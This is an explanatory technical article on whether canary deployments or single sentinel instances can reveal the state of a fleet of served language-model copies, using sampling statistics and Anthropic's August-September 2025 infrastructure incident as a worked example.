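# Whether a canary deployment or a sentinel instance can represent a fleet of AI systems

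## Fleets, canaries and sentinels

A company that offers a large language model to the public runs many copies of it, because no single machine could answer all its users. The copies that one operator runs, with their hardware, software and settings, form a *fleet*, and each running copy is an *instance*. Operators usually watch a few instances and infer the condition of the rest. In a *canary deployment*, the operator sends a small share of traffic to a new version and compares that version with the old one before a wider release. With a *sentinel instance*, the operator continuously tests one copy or endpoint (an address that receives requests) and uses the results to judge the others.

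Both practices assume that the copies are alike. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied that the model was an unchanging file loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers running the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). Seventeen months later, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described several faults, including a routing error that at first affected about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model. In the worst hour it affected 16%, while other users continued to get normal answers.

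### The path of one request

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test, the assistant's software sends the question, standing instructions and earlier conversation to the operator's servers. There a *load balancer* picks the instance that will answer. If the operator serves several models, a router usually chooses the model first, and a separate load balancer then forwards the request to one instance in that model's cluster (*RouteBalance*, 2026). *GoodServe* (Du, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules in common use, such as taking instances in turn or preferring the one with the fewest pending requests. These rules are based on load, speed, memory or stored text rather than the quality of the answers, so a load balancer following them will keep sending work to an instance that responds quickly but gives wrong answers.

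The instances in the pool can run on different hardware. Operators buy chips over several years and keep the old ones in service. Du and colleagues report that Microsoft serves its Office 365 Copilot assistant from a mix of two generations of Nvidia chips and one type from AMD. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each platform needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality on all of them. It also keeps separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs.

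The chosen hardware holds the *weights*, the numbers that training fixed and that most people mean by "the model". The weights do not always sit as one copy in one machine. Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips or more. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a served model that spans 12 machines with 8 chips each, where some machines process the incoming prompts and others generate the answers. The number of copies in such a setup depends on how "copy" is defined.

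The weights give a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The serving software then picks a token at random from the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. Anthropic typically keeps the most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999 and discards the rest. Because the choice is random, two healthy copies will often answer the same question in different words, and so will one copy asked twice.

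Switching off the random draw does not remove all the variation. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a user can receive two different completions of one prompt solely because the server batched it with different requests. The individual chip seems to matter less than one might guess, since in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) different physical cards of the same type produced identical outputs. The variation there came from the software and from how each type of chip lays out its calculations.

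While an instance works on an answer, it holds intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. *Position* (2026), a paper on the algorithms behind model serving, treats the assignment of a request to a worker as irrevocable, since moving the request would mean moving its whole cache. Du and colleagues send less data by transferring only the tokens and letting the new instance recompute the rest, so two instances can each write part of one answer. More often, a user stays with the same server. Anthropic calls its routing "sticky" because follow-up requests will probably go to the server that handled the first one. A fault on one server then affects a few users heavily instead of being spread across all of them.

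The answer finally returns to the assistant's software, the *harness*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from a context to an output, and a harness as the system around it that determines what text the model gets, which tools it may call and where the state of the work is stored. In the programmer's case, the harness runs the command that the model proposed, appends the result to the session history and sends a new, longer request, and it may repeat this for dozens of rounds. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that tool outputs and test results accumulate and take up the limited space in the model's input, and that the model does worse when the useful information gets lost among them. The model can therefore do worse in one session than in another on the same server minutes apart.

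A copy is a set of weights running on particular hardware, with a particular software build and settings, alongside whatever other requests are in the batch, at some point in a user's session. Clinton's frozen file covers only the weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* observes that providers may change the weights without changing the model name, so outsiders cannot assume that even the weights stay the same.

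### The state of a fleet as a distribution

If copies can differ in all these ways, one test cannot show how the whole fleet is behaving. Let p(i, c) be the probability that instance i misbehaves, in some defined sense, when it receives context c, where the context is everything that goes into the model (instructions, history and question). Let w(i, c) be the share of the fleet's requests in which instance i receives context c. The fleet's overall rate of misbehaviour is then the sum of w(i, c) × p(i, c) over all instances and contexts.

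An operator's dashboard usually displays the overall failure rate, but a rate of 1% could mean either that every instance fails on one request in a hundred or that one instance in a hundred fails on every request. The state of the fleet is the distribution of behaviour across instances and the contexts they receive, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs. By this definition, a fleet can get worse because its routing changes, even if every instance stays the same. In August 2025, for example, an ordinary load-balancing change sent a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

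A *common shift* changes the behaviour of all instances, such as when new weights are installed everywhere or someone edits instructions that every copy receives. A *local fault* affects only some instances, requests or sessions. Any instance will carry a common shift, so watching a few is enough in principle. A local fault shows up only if the watched instances include an affected one and the test inputs trigger the fault. For example, a defect that garbles only very long conversations may be present on every server in the fleet, but an operator who tests only with short questions will never find it.

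### Canary deployment

Canary deployment came to AI from software operations. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's workbook on keeping large services reliable, describes canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and using the results to decide whether to continue the rollout. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The name comes from the canaries that miners took into coal mines. Because the birds are smaller than people and breathe faster, poisonous gas overcame them first.

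The metaphor is misleading in one way. The bird was useful because it was known to be more sensitive than the miners, but a canary server is no more sensitive than the other servers. It gets the change earlier, and it is informative only to the extent that it resembles them.

In an example from Google, a new version fails 20% of its requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic, rather than all traffic, reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1%. This limits the damage but makes the fault hard to spot, because 1% may look like the normal error rate. To see the fault clearly, the operator has to record each version's errors separately. The canary must also be large enough and run long enough to receive a representative sample of requests. To catch defects that appear only under heavy load, it should run at a busy hour.

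AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes how to run a canary deployment on SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models. The operator first sets alarms on chosen measurements of the endpoint. SageMaker then starts a full set of new servers beside the old ones. In the sample configuration, 30% of the new servers begin to take traffic, followed by a ten-minute wait that AWS calls the baking period. If any alarm goes off, all traffic returns to the old servers. If none does, the remaining traffic moves over and a final baking period begins. SageMaker then waits another ten minutes before shutting down the old servers.

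The rule in this procedure is a set of preset alarms. The documented steps do not compare new servers with old ones over the same ten minutes, so an operator who wants that comparison would have to add it. The short wait is also better suited to catching faults that appear at once. Google notes that a simple measure, such as the share of successful queries, can be assessed quickly, while others need more time or a larger canary. A slight drop in the accuracy of answers presumably takes longer to detect.

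### Sentinel instances

"Sentinel instance" has no settled meaning in AI work. The working definition here is a copy or endpoint that the operator tests continuously as a stand-in for the others, typically by sending it *probes*, fixed inputs repeated over time so that changes in the answers can be measured. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the nearest established phrase, "Sentinel Agent", differently, for a separate component that monitors messages between other agents and flags or blocks suspicious ones. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents' status reports, adopts the term in that second sense.

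Public health uses the word "sentinel" in much the same way. In sentinel surveillance, a prearranged sample of clinics or laboratories reports every case of certain conditions as a guide to trends in the whole population. According to *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), this works very well for large problems but may miss rare events. *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data* (Redondo-Bravo, Zureick and colleagues, 2025) compared Covid-19 figures from sentinel sites in Argentina, Chile and Mexico with nationwide reporting. It found good agreement on 17 of 21 measures, and poor agreement only where the sentinel sites made up about 1% of facilities or fewer. Unlike a clinic, which treats real patients from its district, a sentinel instance may receive only probes.

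### Three claims about a fleet

"The model is fine" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

A canary deployment tests whether a new version is worse than the old one by running both over the same period. The comparison is relative, so if the old version has deteriorated, an equally bad new version will pass. Google warns that the canary and the control can change together, and advises operators to check absolute targets as well.

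The claim that one instance represents a fleet can mean that all copies behave alike now. Testing this requires comparing instances at the same time and on the same inputs, with some drawn from each *stratum* of the fleet (each group that shares a hardware type, region or software build). Neither a canary nor a single sentinel provides this comparison.

It can also mean that the fleet has not changed since some baseline. A sentinel suits this claim because the operator can compare today's answers to a probe with last month's. Strictly, though, the result covers only the sentinel. To extend it to the fleet, the operator has to assume that the other copies behave like the sentinel and have continued to do so. This is the claim about likeness again, and the sentinel provides no evidence for it. Comparisons over time are also weaker because other conditions change. Google considers before-and-after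 evaluation risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change; people use a service differently at the weekend, for example. Fixed probes remove the variation that comes from users' inputs but not the variation that comes from server load.

Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. All the instances in a fleet may behave alike and still perform worse than they did in January. A fleet may also be unchanged since its baseline but contain a faulty pool, because the pool was already faulty when the operator recorded the baseline.

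### Telling a difference from chance

Because models answer partly at random, two sets of answers will differ somewhat even when nothing is wrong. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same source. The observations might be failures, scores, lengths of answers or the answers themselves. The quality of a test is described by its *false-alarm rate*, which is how often it signals a difference when there is none, and its *power*, which is how often it detects a difference of a given size.

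Suppose an old version fails 2% of requests, and the operator compares 1,000 requests to it with 1,000 to the new version. The operator raises an alarm if the new version has at least 11 more failures than the old. If the two versions are equally good, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the new version fails 3% of requests, the rule catches it a little less than half the time. With 10,000 requests to each version and an alarm at 33 extra failures, the false-alarm rate stays at about 5%, and the rule catches the 3% failure rate more than 99% of the time. Without more data, the operator can reduce false alarms only by missing more bad releases, and can catch more bad releases only by accepting more false alarms. In Google's account, too strict a definition of acceptable behaviour rejects good releases, and too loose a definition lets bad ones through.

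The same test works for all three claims, with the two samples coming from two versions, two instances, or one endpoint on two dates. The arithmetic above also assumes that the requests are independent and drawn from everything the operator wants to judge. Requests that all went to one server do not meet that condition. A thousand of them measure that server precisely but, where servers differ, provide very little information about the rest.

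## How much a few instances can reveal about many

An operator can detect a shift common to all instances by testing just one. The power of the test then depends on how many questions the operator asks, not on how many instances answer them.

### One copy and a common shift

The arithmetic uses two formulas from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests. The *standard error* of a measured pass rate, the typical size of its chance error, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the pass rate and n is the number of independent questions. The squared standard error of the difference between two separate samples' pass rates is the sum of their squared standard errors.

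Suppose the pass rate changes from a to b. The operator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test (one that reacts to a change in either direction) and wants 80% power. Each of the two samples then needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. To detect a fall from 80% to 60%, the operator needs 79 questions before the change and 79 after it. A fall from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 each time. The number of instances does not appear in the formula.

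Using the same instance for both samples has an advantage. If the sentinel has always scored two points below the other instances because of its hardware, that gap is in both samples and cancels out when the operator compares them. The change in the sentinel's score is then a fair estimate of the common shift, provided the shift is about equally large in every instance.

The n in the formula counts independent questions, which may be far fewer than the answers collected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions for each of two test sets and worded each question six ways, making 180 probes per set. A model that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others, so Kaplan counts 30 independent units, not 180. Repeating the same question also has diminishing value. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions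 range evenly from hopeless to trivial, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance (the squared standard error). The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only new questions can reduce it.

An operator can check the noise by taking two samples from an unchanged model and comparing them. Kaplan calls this a null test, since the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. The test is useful because the noise can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that the results of testing one model twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

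### When the test finds no failures

Operators often test for rare, serious failures and see none. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent queries all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value is the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 1,000 queries without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 queries would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

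The rule became known through a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons reporting operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The data were still compatible with a rate of such injuries as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. The rule is a good approximation above about 30 trials and tolerable at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

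Pig farmers use the same arithmetic. *OptisampleTM*, a paper about a planning tool for herd testing, describes a common practice of testing 30 weaned pigs for a respiratory virus. After four such rounds without a positive result, the farm concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the herd are infected, which matches the 3/30 given by the rule of three. The paper's model shows that this fixed scheme works better for some herds than others, because their risk of bringing in infected animals differs.

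The rule holds only if the trials are independent, each has the same chance of failure, and the tester notices every failure. The trials must also come from the population that the conclusion is about. If a sentinel gives a thousand answers without a failure, the rule therefore puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the sentinel's own failure rate for prompts like the ones it received. The same limit would apply to the fleet only if each query had gone to a newly chosen random instance and had resembled the fleet's real traffic.

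The limit is also pessimistic rather than a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when people combine several such limits. If ten servers each return 300 clean answers, each server has a limit of 1%. Averaging the ten limits gives 1% again, but treating the answers as one sample of 3,000 gives 0.1%. The 0.1% limit is right for the ten servers together if the answers are independent, but too optimistic if answers from the same server tend to fail or succeed together.

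### Finding a faulty instance

A local fault poses a different problem, because the operator has to test an affected instance before any number of questions can help. Let p be the share of instances that are faulty, and suppose the operator picks k instances at random from a large fleet. The chance that all k are healthy is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of including at least one faulty instance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

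Rearranging the formula shows that reaching a chosen confidence level c takes ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) instances. European veterinary advisers use this form to decide how many animals to sample when they suspect foot-and-mouth disease (*Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*).

Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If these had been the shares of faulty instances in a fleet, an operator would need 373 random instances at 0.8%, or 18 at 16%, for a 95% chance of including a faulty one. A sample of 18 would have only a 13% chance at the lower share. At that share, an operator who picked a new random instance each day would need more than a year to reach 95%.

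The formula needs a correction in a small fleet, because an operator will not test the same instance twice. Sampling without replacement follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* applies to consignments of salamanders. If 10 instances out of 1,000 are faulty, testing 20 finds at least one of them about 18% of the time, and the simple formula gives almost the same answer. The two results diverge when the sample is a large part of the fleet. For a 95% chance of finding a faulty instance among the same 1,000, an operator needs to test 258, while the simple formula gives 299. If one instance in a fleet of 20 is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the share of the fleet tested, so testing ten gives a 50% chance.

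These figures cover only the chance of picking a faulty instance, and the operator still has to recognise the fault. Research on animal disease has a standard way to account for this. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of at least one detection as 1 − (1 − p × Se)ᵏ, where Se is the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that an infected animal tests positive. If a test recognises a faulty instance only half the time, the operator must sample 748 instances instead of 373.

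Sensitivity depends on how many probes each instance receives and how often the fault appears. If a fault garbles one answer in a hundred on the affected servers, a ten-probe test will miss it about 90% of the time. With 300 probes, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. If the fault lowers quality without producing obvious errors, the operator has to compare pass rates, and detecting even a fall from 80% to 60% with 80% power takes 79 questions per instance.

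Testing hundreds of instances this way also produces false alarms. If 0.8% of instances are faulty, a random sample of 373 would include about three faulty ones, and the test would recognise two or three of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 18 healthy instances. Meletis and colleagues note that analysts of disease surveillance usually assume no false alarms, because officials follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. An operator can do the same by retesting the flagged instances with new questions.

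Only a perfect test of every instance can show that none is faulty. Before testing a sample, however, the operator can choose a share p, which veterinary researchers call the *design prevalence*. A clean result can then show that a fault at least that common would probably have been found. Meletis and colleagues describe this as quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence. If one random instance passes a perfect test, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 95% of the fleet is faulty, which is nearly useless.

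### Many queries to few instances

An operator may want to estimate the fleet's average failure rate as well as find faults. Answers from the same instance tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 queries sent to ten instances tend to give a less precise estimate than 10,000 independent queries would. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many households in a few villages. They measure the loss of precision with the *design effect*, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by the variance that an equally large sample of independent units would give.

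Kish and colleagues (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, derive it in a few lines. Take m results from one cluster, each with variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them. If the results were independent, their sum would have variance mv. Correlation adds a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Dividing this by mv gives the design effect:

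1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of queries by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent queries that would be equally precise. In a fleet, m is the number of queries per instance, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between instances. With 1,000 queries to each of ten instances and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 51, and the 10,000 queries are worth about 196 independent ones. Spreading the same 10,000 queries more widely makes them worth much more:

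| Instances tested | Queries to each | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,897 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Additional queries to the same instance soon add little information. As the number of queries m grows, the effective sample size from one instance approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. At a ρ of 0.05, even unlimited queries to one sentinel are worth no more than 20 independent queries to the fleet.

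The 0.05 comes from household surveys. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give 0.03 to 0.05 as examples of small but non-negligible values. They also warn against carrying a design effect over from one survey to another without examining its components, and servers differ from villages much more than villages differ from each other. An operator would have to measure ρ in its own fleet by comparing several instances, because a single sentinel can't show how instances differ.

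Some properties have a much higher ρ. Kalton and colleagues mention access to a clinic in the village, which either everyone or no one in a village has, so asking a second villager adds nothing. Similarly, if a fleet's 1% failure rate comes from one instance in a hundred failing every time, ρ is 1, and a thousand queries to one instance count as a single observation. If the failures are spread evenly over all instances, ρ is 0 and each query counts as a separate observation.

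Ignoring clusters can greatly overstate the precision of a result. Miller recalculated the standard error for Anthropic models' published results on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the clusters made it 3.05 times as large. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the questions gave only about as much precision as one-ninth as many independent questions would have. The clusters in this test are passages, but the same calculation applies to instances.

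Some instances can be faulty even when ρ is low. If 0.8% of instances pass 60% of requests and the rest pass 80%, ρ is only about 0.002, because so few instances differ from the others. Testing ten instances with 1,000 queries each would then give a fairly precise estimate of the fleet's average, but the sample would have a 92% chance of including none of the faulty instances.

### Dilution in the fleet average

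An operator could measure the whole fleet's traffic instead of choosing instances. The data would then be certain to include affected requests, but mixed with many more normal ones. Suppose a fault cuts the pass rate from 80% to 60% on 0.8% of requests. The fleet's average falls by 0.8% of 20 points, from 80% to 79.84%. By the formula for two samples, detecting this fall takes about 980,000 requests before the fault and as many after it. Comparing the affected pool directly with a healthy one takes only 79 requests from each.

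The difference is so large because the required sample size varies with the inverse square of the change in the average. When the affected share halves, the dip in the average also halves, and the operator needs about four times as many requests. At a share of 16%, the average falls to 76.8%, and the operator needs about 2,600 requests in each sample. When a fault spreads from 0.8% to 16% of traffic, the number of requests needed to detect it in the average therefore falls by a factor of nearly 400, but by then the fault affects twenty times as many requests.

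A large operator may well have a million requests to compare, although grading that many answers is expensive. A greater difficulty is that other things can also move the average by 0.16 points. If users send more hard questions, and 0.8% of traffic shifts from tasks with an 80% pass rate to tasks with a 60% pass rate, the average falls by that amount even though nothing is wrong with the fleet. Comparing more requests would make the operator more certain that the average fell, but wouldn't show why.

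Averaging over different kinds of question can hide a change in the same way. A preliminary run of Kaplan's tests covered seven dimensions of a model's behaviour. The overall score did not change, but scores on individual dimensions did, most clearly on self-interest and acceptance of human oversight.

The figure of 79 assumes that the operator knows which pool to test. An operator who doesn't know could divide the fleet into 125 equal pools, each with 0.8% of the traffic, and test them all. Dividing the 5% threshold by 125 for each test would keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%. Each sample would then need 192 requests, for a total of 48,000 if each pool has its own comparison sample. That is still about a fortieth of the nearly two million requests needed for the two fleet averages. The saving depends on the fault following the boundaries between pools. If the fault affects 0.8%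 of the requests in every pool, dividing the fleet makes it no easier to detect.

### Random and hand-picked sentinels

All the probabilities for finding a local fault depend on the operator picking instances at random. In practice, an engineer is likely to have chosen the sentinel because it was easy to reach or seemed typical.

In *Designing Household Survey Samples*, the UN Statistics Division describes a *probability sample* as one in which every unit has a nonzero chance of selection that the researcher can calculate. The chances need not be equal, since the researcher can correct for known differences by weighting the results. If the researcher excludes some villages because they are hard to reach, their chance is zero, and the results apply only to the villages that remained eligible. The handbook says that no comparable statistical theory exists for samples that experts select by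 judgement, so nobody can calculate how far such a sample is likely to be wrong, and often even the direction of the error is unknown.

A hand-picked sentinel is a judgement sample of one. If it runs on one type of chip in one region, the other chip types and regions had no chance of selection, so neither the 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ formula nor any confidence limit derived from the sentinel's answers applies to them. Choosing a typical instance does not solve this, because an engineer can judge typicality only by known properties, such as the chip and the software build, and an unexpected fault may depend on something else. The handbook also reports that interviewers who are allowed to choose households get a biased sample, partly because they avoid the difficult ones. An engineer who prefers to test on a stable, lightly loaded server may introduce a similar bias.

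Sending probes through the public endpoint is closer to random selection, but the sample may still not be random. A load balancer picks instances by its own rules, and if follow-up requests tend to return to the same server, a thousand probes from one account may reach only a few servers. The operator can check this by recording which instance answered each probe, but an outside tester usually cannot.

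Choosing by judgement can still be the better way to find a fault. Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the animals most likely to be infected, and an operator who distrusts a newly installed type of server should likewise test that type first. If the suspicion is right, this will find the fault sooner than random sampling would. But if the new servers pass, the operator learns little about the old ones without sound estimates of how the risk differs between the two.

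### What identical weights and software justify

An engineer might object that this treats servers too much like villages, since villages have separate histories while an operator builds its instances to be the same. If two copies have the same weights, software and settings, there is good reason to expect a defect in any of these to appear on both, so one clean instance is evidence about the other.

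This objection has support in statistics. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticise the rule of three for ignoring what people know before they collect data. They argue that this prior information is especially valuable when a test has found no failures, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" in using it. That all instances run the same build is prior information of this kind.

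In a hypothetical example, an operator believes before testing that there is a 90% chance of no fault, a 5% chance of a fault on every instance, and a 5% chance of a local fault, meaning one on 0.8% of instances. The operator tests one random instance with a test that never misses a fault, and it passes. This rules out a fault on every instance, but the probability of a local fault rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because one alternative is gone and a pass was almost as likely with a local fault as with no fault. If 373 random instances had passed, the probability of a local fault would have fallen to about 0.3%.

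In this example, the sentinel eliminated half of the operator's original concern. But the confidence that no local fault existed came almost entirely from the operator's prior belief. Identical weights and software support that belief only for faults that originate in the weights or software and appear under all conditions. They do not rule out a fault that depends on chip type, server load, request routing or conversation length. The operator must also have verified that the copies are identical, because a missed update is itself a local fault.

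## How copies with the same weights come to behave differently on different servers

Anthropic's incident of August and September 2025 is a detailed public example of copies behaving differently for reasons unrelated to their weights. Anthropic traced users' complaints to three infrastructure faults, each of which affected only some servers, models or requests.

### The Claude incident of August and September 2025

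Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and by then the faults overlapped.

| Fault | Where | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
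| Corrupted output | TPU servers of Anthropic's own API | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September |
| Wrong token selection | TPU servers | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access to it through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The second and third faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

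The misrouting began on 5 August, while Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the servers for that version. The postmortem says the misrouted requests got worse answers but does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the same servers, and the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

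A sentinel's chance of detecting the problem would have depended on its platform. For a 95% chance of catching a misrouted request, it would have needed to check 373 randomly picked requests when 0.8% were misrouted, about 1,660 at the Bedrock peak, and at least 750,000 on Vertex AI. A sentinel on Vertex AI would probably have found nothing wrong, which would have been an accurate result for that platform.

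In the second fault, a misconfigured performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes the first notice, in which Anthropic attributed a 56.5-hour disruption to Opus 4.1 to a rollout of its "inference stack", the software that runs the model. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. An operator who has seen many unfounded complaints has some reason to discount early ones, even when they are true.

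Anthropic's list of affected models also grew during the investigation. On 9 September, Anthropic reported in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 and was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list.

### Share of requests and share of users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the misrouting had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is much larger than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many requests. If requests are misrouted independently, a user's chance of being affected follows the formula for finding a faulty instance, with requests in place of instances. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected. When 16% are misrouted,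 a user who sends two has a 29% chance. A coding assistant can send dozens of requests for a single task, so even a small routing fault soon affects many of its users.

The requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was sticky. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 400 of the 50,000 requests (0.8%) are misrouted. If the load balancer picks a new server for every request, about 331 users get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If it keeps each user on the same server, eight users get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get none.

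The same number of bad requests would produce very different complaints depending on how they were spread among users. In one case a third of users would notice an occasional lapse, and in the other a handful would find the model useless. Claude's real traffic lay somewhere between the two, since people start new sessions and may land on a different server each time. This helps explain why Anthropic received contradictory reports.

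### How the compiler fault arose

Anthropic found the third fault particularly hard to diagnose. It affected the step in which the server chooses the next token.

To choose among the most probable tokens, the server must rank them. On TPUs the probabilities are spread over many chips, which must exchange data to produce the ranking. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is, was zero. At zero the server should always take the most probable token. Anthropic deployed a workaround for that case.

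The underlying cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, is allowed by default to convert some operations to fp32 to speed them up. Two operations that should agree on the most probable token may then work with differently rounded numbers.

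A simplified example shows how rounding can remove the most likely token. Suppose one operation works in fp32 and computes the highest probability as 0.4010. A second operation works in bf16 and keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high. Around 0.4, bf16 can only store values about 0.002 apart, so the second operation rounds the most likely token's probability down to about 0.4004 and discards the token.

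In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the token-selection code that fixed the mismatch, and at the same time removed the December workaround because it believed the cause was gone. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The TPU code used *approximate top-k*, an operation that finds the k most probable tokens quickly but may get some of the least probable of them wrong. Those mistakes should hardly matter, because the server rarely picks such tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the operation returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable token.

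The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code gave correct results when Anthropic's engineers ran it on ordinary CPUs. A sentinel on another chip type would therefore have missed the fault, and a TPU sentinel might have missed it too if it had too little traffic to form the affected batch sizes.

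Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which no longer had the large speed penalty that had once ruled it out, and standardised some more operations on fp32.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and deployed changes to small canary groups first. The postmortem does not give the size or duration of those canaries, so an outsider cannot tell whether they included the affected combinations of model, chip and batch size.

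Anthropic says one reason its benchmarks missed the degradation is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer with a stray token may still reach the right result and score full marks. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. Because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, the complaints looked like random deterioration. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

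The misrouting would have been hard to catch by testing the model alone, because Sonnet 4 could pass every benchmark on a correctly configured server while the load balancer was sending real users to other servers. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives the misrouting as an example of the kind of fault they should catch. It has developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, and has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

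InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, an outside engineer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual pieces of code. He objected that Anthropic's response was simply to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for approximate top-k, since a unit test could compare its output with an exact ranking at many batch sizes. However, a fault that depends on neighbouring operations may not appear when the operation is tested alone, and a unit test of token selection would not have revealed the misrouting.

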